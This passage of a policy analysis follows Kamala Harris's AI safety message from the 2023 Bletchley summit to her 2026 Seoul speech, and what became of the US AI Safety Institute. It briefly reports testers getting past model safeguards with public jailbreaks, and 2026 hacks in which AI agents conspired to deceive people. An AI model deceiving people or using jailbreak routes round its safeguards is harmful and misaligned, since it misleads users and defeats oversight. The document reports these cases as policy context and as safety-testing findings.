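Harris told reporters that ensuring civil society had "an equal voice at the table" had been a priority, and that the United States had made "a great impact there". The guest list looks balanced on paper, with the UK government listing 46 organisations under academia and civil society and 40 under industry. Half of the industry organisations were American, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

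But the first of those categories is very broad. At least 17 of the 46 were universities or university institutes. Others were national academies, a British government research agency and the research arm of an AI company, Cohere. Groups that campaign for people affected by AI were a small minority, and the list included no trade unions. That is awkward for Harris's position, because her officials listed workers first among the voices they said nobody should sideline.

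Before Harris arrived, more than 100 organisations had complained about the summit's closed format in an open letter to Sunak, dated 30 October. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) introduced the letter, in which the signatories argued that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data, organised the letter with the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. In the passage UNI Global Union quoted, the signatories objected to a "closed-door event" preoccupied with "remote 'existential risks'" when millions of people were already feeling AI's harms. Their position was close to Harris's, but they complained that they had no way to argue it at Bletchley themselves.

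Civil society groups that attended were also dissatisfied. Several signed the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for enforceable regulation and independent testing. They wrote that only "a small subset" of the groups working on AI had been invited, and that they could not speak for everyone affected. The signatories included Alondra Nelson and Deb Raji, who were among those due to attend after Harris's staff had reportedly pressed for civil society invitations. Her office may well have helped some critics of the summit get invited, but those critics did not think they had an equal voice there.

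Civil society was less well represented on the second day than on the first. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, addressed the leaders and executives that afternoon. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She warned that the pursuit of ever larger models was concentrating power in a handful of companies, and called the voluntary agreement on testing "fragile" until legislators wrote it into law. She also cited Harris's examples of the elderly patient and the wrongly imprisoned man to argue that the fundamental question was "safety for whom?" The published statement on testing names the governments and companies that took part, but no civil society organisation.

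British officials thought the critics exaggerated. Mian told MPs that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold", and that the groups invited fit neither description. Clifford added that one roundtable had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who appeared to be working class. These are fair answers to the charge that the summit ignored present harms, but they do not support the claim of an equal voice, because a government can put bias on the agenda without inviting the people who suffer from it.

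### How the hosts received her message

According to Green's pool report, Harris left believing that her message about the full spectrum of risks was, in Green's words, "well-received". When a reporter asked whether the other leaders now understood that message better, Harris replied that the American voice in the discussion had been "significant", then moved on to civil society. She did not say that she had changed anyone's mind.

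Sunak's praise at Downing Street is weak evidence, since a prime minister would not criticise a speech by his closest ally's representative in front of the cameras. Better evidence comes from the chair's summary, in which the British wrote that participants on both days wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. This is very nearly what Harris was asking for, but the British attributed the idea first to Sunak's speech of 26 October and did not mention hers. Clifford later told MPs that countries still held "a broad range of views" on whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues, and that he expected "fierce international debate" about it.

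Some of the press thought Harris had upstaged her host. In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of its announcements "insensitive". The same article reported that Harris had given her speech away from Bletchley to attract more coverage and that her team was pleased with the result. Nigel Toon, who ran the British chip company Graphcore, told reporters it was "fascinating" that the Americans had announced an institute just as Britain did, according to Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope*. Raimondo did little to dispel the impression when she told the summit that "we will compete as nations".

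Both governments denied any friction. A source in Sunak's office told The Independent that the speech was "all part of it". A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed London of its planned institute months earlier, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. If so, the Americans did not take Sunak by surprise, and he probably knew another institute was coming when he promised the world's first. At his closing press conference, he welcomed the US institute as what he had wanted the summit to achieve.

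Harris took some of the attention from Sunak, but there is little sign that she hurt him in any other way. He got China's signature on the Declaration, the testing arrangement and two more summits. Even the Politico article that the Tech Oversight Project (2024) reprinted, which referred to "the side-eye from Harris in London", described his first day as a quiet success and the Declaration as a diplomatic coup.

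Her speech caused more trouble for the British government in Parliament. At the hearing on 8 November, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, quoted Harris's plans for the American institute to give regulators technical guidance on matters such as algorithmic discrimination. He asked whether Britain's institute would do the same. Mian said it was too early for a definitive answer. Clark replied that Britain was therefore behind the United States, which Mian denied. When Clark pressed him on whether biased software for screening tenants was a safety issue, Mian said that safety "includes issues that are presenting now".

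## What became of the US AI Safety Institute, the other announcements and Harris's position

The US AI Safety Institute, which Clark held up as an example to Britain, had on paper the broad remit Harris wanted. According to the White House fact sheet on her announcements, it would build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, by writing guidelines and benchmarks and by evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, including through red-teaming. It would also give regulators technical guidance on algorithmic discrimination, watermarks for AI-generated content, transparency and privacy, and share research with similar bodies abroad, including Britain's.

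Harris told reporters at Bletchley Park that the institute was in Biden's executive order, but the order never mentions an AI Safety Institute. The closest thing in it is an AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security was to set up to advise on critical infrastructure. The fact sheet is correct that the administration created the institute through the Commerce Department, inside NIST. Harris's mistake is understandable, because the order gave NIST much of the testing work that the institute then took on. Because the order had not created the institute, the institute survived when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

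### Testing under Biden

In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the executive order, as the institute's first director. The Commerce Department launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to work with the institute. In April, Raimondo and Donelan signed an agreement for the American and British institutes to test models together. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, like the arrangement at Bletchley.

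The two institutes published their first joint results in November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber attacks and software development, and had checked how well its safeguards held up. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December.

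Neither report covered discrimination. Even while Harris was vice president, the institute's published tests of new models were closer to Sunak's list of risks than to hers. A practical reason was that governments have classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack, whereas a biased tenant-screening tool is usually a different product from a frontier model, and testers would have to examine it where landlords use it. The institute did some of the broader work, publishing a report in November 2024 on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. NIST's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI also covered harmful bias.

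### The revoked order and the first new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Companies no longer had to report on their largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule for those reports in September 2024 but had not finished it.

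Kelly left in February. That month Vice President JD Vance, Harris's successor, told the Paris summit, the second after Bletchley, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He told it to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. He also told it to look for security flaws and foreign influence in other countries' AI, and to resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies. The duties he listed did not include addressing discrimination.

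In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) described the change as a more than cosmetic shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. That is right about the guidance for regulators, which the new remit left out. It is less true of the testing, since the institute had already been testing for most of the dangers Lutnick listed.

In its best-known publication of 2025, released in September, the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Harris had promised this kind of safety test. But the centre also compared the models on cost and on how often they repeated Chinese government narratives, and Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

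Britain had made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had a Labour government at the time, so Trump's hostility to Biden's policies cannot be the whole reason that safety institutes stopped working on discrimination. Harris had wanted one definition of AI safety to cover both kinds of harm, but within two years the British and American institutes were focusing on security.

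### The centre without a leader

The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

By the time of that report, the centre had also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed. OpenAI had by then called on policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

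Its name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean the centre now works only on systems smarter than humans. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, pointed out that it is still part of Lutnick's department after two renamings. Kornbluh, who was ambassador to the OECD under Barack Obama, accuses the administration of reversing progress on testing.

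The most serious finding in the ABC News report is that the centre may have become less independent of the White House. Two former officials said that the White House had recently become involved in supervising it, and that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

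The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement did not confirm or deny the new reporting line.

The evidence for political interference is weak, because it comes from two unnamed people who described an informal arrangement, not a case in which anyone changed a result. But the centre never had much formal independence, because a cabinet secretary created it and Congress did not pass the bills that would have given it a permanent basis in law. Publication was the best protection against interference, since it let outside experts check the centre's methods and conclusions. Without it, they cannot tell whether the critics are right.

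Of the tasks in the 2023 fact sheet, evaluating models for dangerous capabilities has survived best, though the public no longer sees the results. The centre's job still includes developing standards, but no longer includes the promised guidance on discrimination. It is harder to judge what the centre still does with foreign institutes.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Harris's other announcements had mixed results, and the least noticed, draft rules for how federal agencies use AI, may have lasted best. The White House budget office published them on the day of her London speech. According to the White House fact sheet, agencies would have to assess the effects of AI systems on people's rights and safety, monitor the risks, train the staff who operate them, consult the public and offer ways to appeal. The rules would cover uses such as health care, benefits, policing and immigration.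 They were Harris's answer to the harms she described in her speech, at least where the government itself was responsible.

Harris announced the final version in March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December that year to put the safeguards in place or, with some exceptions, stop using the systems. As an example, she said that if the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients, it would first have to show that the system did not produce racially biased diagnoses.

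Trump's budget office replaced these rules in April 2025 but kept more of them than his rhetoric suggested. For "high-impact" uses of AI, agencies still have to test systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that does not comply. The new rules dropped the specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and gave agencies another year to comply, until April 2026. The testing requirement can still help a veteran with a faulty diagnosis, but an agency no longer has to show that its system works equally well for different racial groups, which was the point of Harris's example.

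### The declaration on military AI

The United States published its declaration on the military use of AI in February 2023. It commits governments to follow international humanitarian law, train personnel properly, build in safeguards, and test and legally review their systems. Harris announced in London that 30 countries had joined, but the White House fact sheet lists 31, not counting the United States, and is correct. Harris was still using the lower figure in 2026.

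By the end of 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding, has no system for checking compliance and does not ban any weapon. In February 2026 the United States, like China, declined to sign a separate statement of principles at an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. This suggests that the United States had lost interest in leading the effort it started, although the refusal did not cancel the earlier declaration.

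### The $200 million from foundations

The third announcement was that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Open Society, had together committed more than $200 million to work on Harris's priorities. Those priorities included protecting democracy and rights, helping workers through the changes AI brings, and making AI more transparent. The foundations also formed a network to coordinate new grants.

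It is difficult to say what difference the foundations' promise made. The fact sheet did not set a deadline, break the sum down by foundation or specify how much of it was new money, so it cannot be used to check whether they kept the promise. But in October 2025, six of the ten joined four other funders in Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years with similar aims. The promise had an advantage over the institute because it did not depend on who was in the White House.

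### Harris and AI after the summit

Harris said much less about the dangers of AI when she ran for president. In her August 2024 speech accepting the Democratic nomination, she mentioned AI only as a field America should lead, and promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the 21st century. Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation* (2025) reported that she spoke at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas, in March 2025, after her defeat.

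Harris returned to the dangers of AI in September 2026, when many other politicians were doing the same. Colvin (2026) reports in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had called for more government oversight after a series of hacks in which AI agents conspired to deceive people. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia called for an AI treaty.

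Harris gave the fullest account of her new position in a speech at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul on 14 October, published as *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances* (Harris, 2026). She said the world had not faced an existential risk of such scale and complexity since the advent of nuclear weapons. She listed three dangers, "by the industry's own admission": bioweapons that could kill millions, cyber attacks that could paralyse financial, energy and health systems, and loss of control over AI agents that "go rogue".

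News reports gave a slightly different list. The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that she named cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control. "AI-enabled weapons" could include armed drones, which are a different problem from engineered diseases. Harris may have described the risks more broadly in conversation at the event, or the reporter may have paraphrased. Her published text is the better guide to what she meant to say.

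Harris had already mentioned cyber attacks and bioweapons in her London speech, but loss of control was new. When she spoke about AI this time, she left out the London examples of a pensioner without a healthcare plan, deepfakes and a father in jail. She still mentioned privacy and equal access to opportunity, but as goals for future rules. She called the risk to the world "existential" and did not ask "existential to whom?", as she had in London.

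Harris had moved close to the position she had set out to broaden in 2023. She did not say she had changed her mind, and she may still believe that both kinds of harm belong in AI safety. In Seoul, she recalled that on her trip to Britain she had called for international safety standards and "rallied 30 nations" on military AI. But she did not mention the institute or the argument that had made the trip controversial.

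She also claimed that the voluntary commitments she had helped secure from AI companies "became the basis of safety laws in California, New York, and Illinois". This is partly true, at least for California, whose 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those leading companies had already written voluntarily. But companies had also promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit of May 2024, the first successor to Bletchley, so the White House commitments were only one of the law's sources.

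### A slowdown, a federal body and a treaty

Harris's proposals have changed more than her list of risks. In 2023 she asked Congress for legislation that would not stifle innovation. In Seoul she said she had called for "a slowdown of frontier AI development" to give governments time to establish guardrails. She wanted the US government to require independent monitoring and testing, transparency and an emergency shut-off, and to bring China into talks, both to slow development and to encourage global testing standards.

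KSTE's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026), citing the technology site The Next Web, reports two proposals that are not in the AI part of her Seoul text. One is a new federal body to oversee the development and testing of AI, and the other is a treaty with countries including China on dangerous uses and the speed of development. The radio station's article is an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reports, so it is weak evidence for the details. Both proposals do fit what Harris said in Seoul, because a federal body could do the monitoring she wants and a treaty is an obvious way to get several countries to slow down together.

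Harris did not say in Seoul whether a slowdown would limit the training of models, their release or both, how long it would last, or who would decide when the guardrails were good enough. Nor did she explain how each country would check that the other was complying. According to KSTE, she argued that America does not have to choose between winning the AI race and making AI safe. This is a new form of her "false choice" argument from 2023, and it is harder to defend alongside a slowdown. America could keep its lead if China agreed to slow down too, but if China refused, Harris would have to choose between keeping that lead and slowing down for safety.

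环球网's *哈里斯警告：遏制AI最严重风险的窗口正在关闭，敦促美国对华开展合作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, presented Harris's remarks alongside a 28 September statement by Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman. Guo said that China was willing to communicate with the United States through channels such as a government dialogue on AI, but that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. He spoke two weeks before Harris did and did not offer to slow anything down.

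### Her critics and the Trump administration

Some of the response to Harris was ridicule. The conservative site RedState published Arama's *Kamala's New AI Warning Meets Her Old 'It's Two Letters!' Explanation* (2026), whose title refers to a July 2023 meeting with labour and civil rights leaders where she introduced AI as "kind of a fancy thing" and added that "it's two letters". The joke has little bearing on whether she is right about the risks. A better objection is that her own administration relied heavily on promises and executive action, and Trump undid the main order in a day. Harris asked for legislation in 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

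Trump's position differs from hers and has not been entirely consistent. In mid-September he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China. Within days, Colvin reported, he was calling the warnings a "HOAX" and himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs".

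Later that month he asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Harris replied in Seoul that the new commitments were not very different from those of 2023, but that her administration had seen voluntary promises as a starting point. That fairly describes what she said in 2023. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the Trump administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

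The dispute is also about the next election. Harris was campaigning for Democrats in the midterms when she went to Seoul, and several of the politicians who spoke about AI that autumn were possible presidential candidates. The election and the hacks both gave her a reason to sound more alarmed, and her public statements cannot show which influenced her more. When asked whether she would run in 2028, she said she had not decided, according to The Straits Times.
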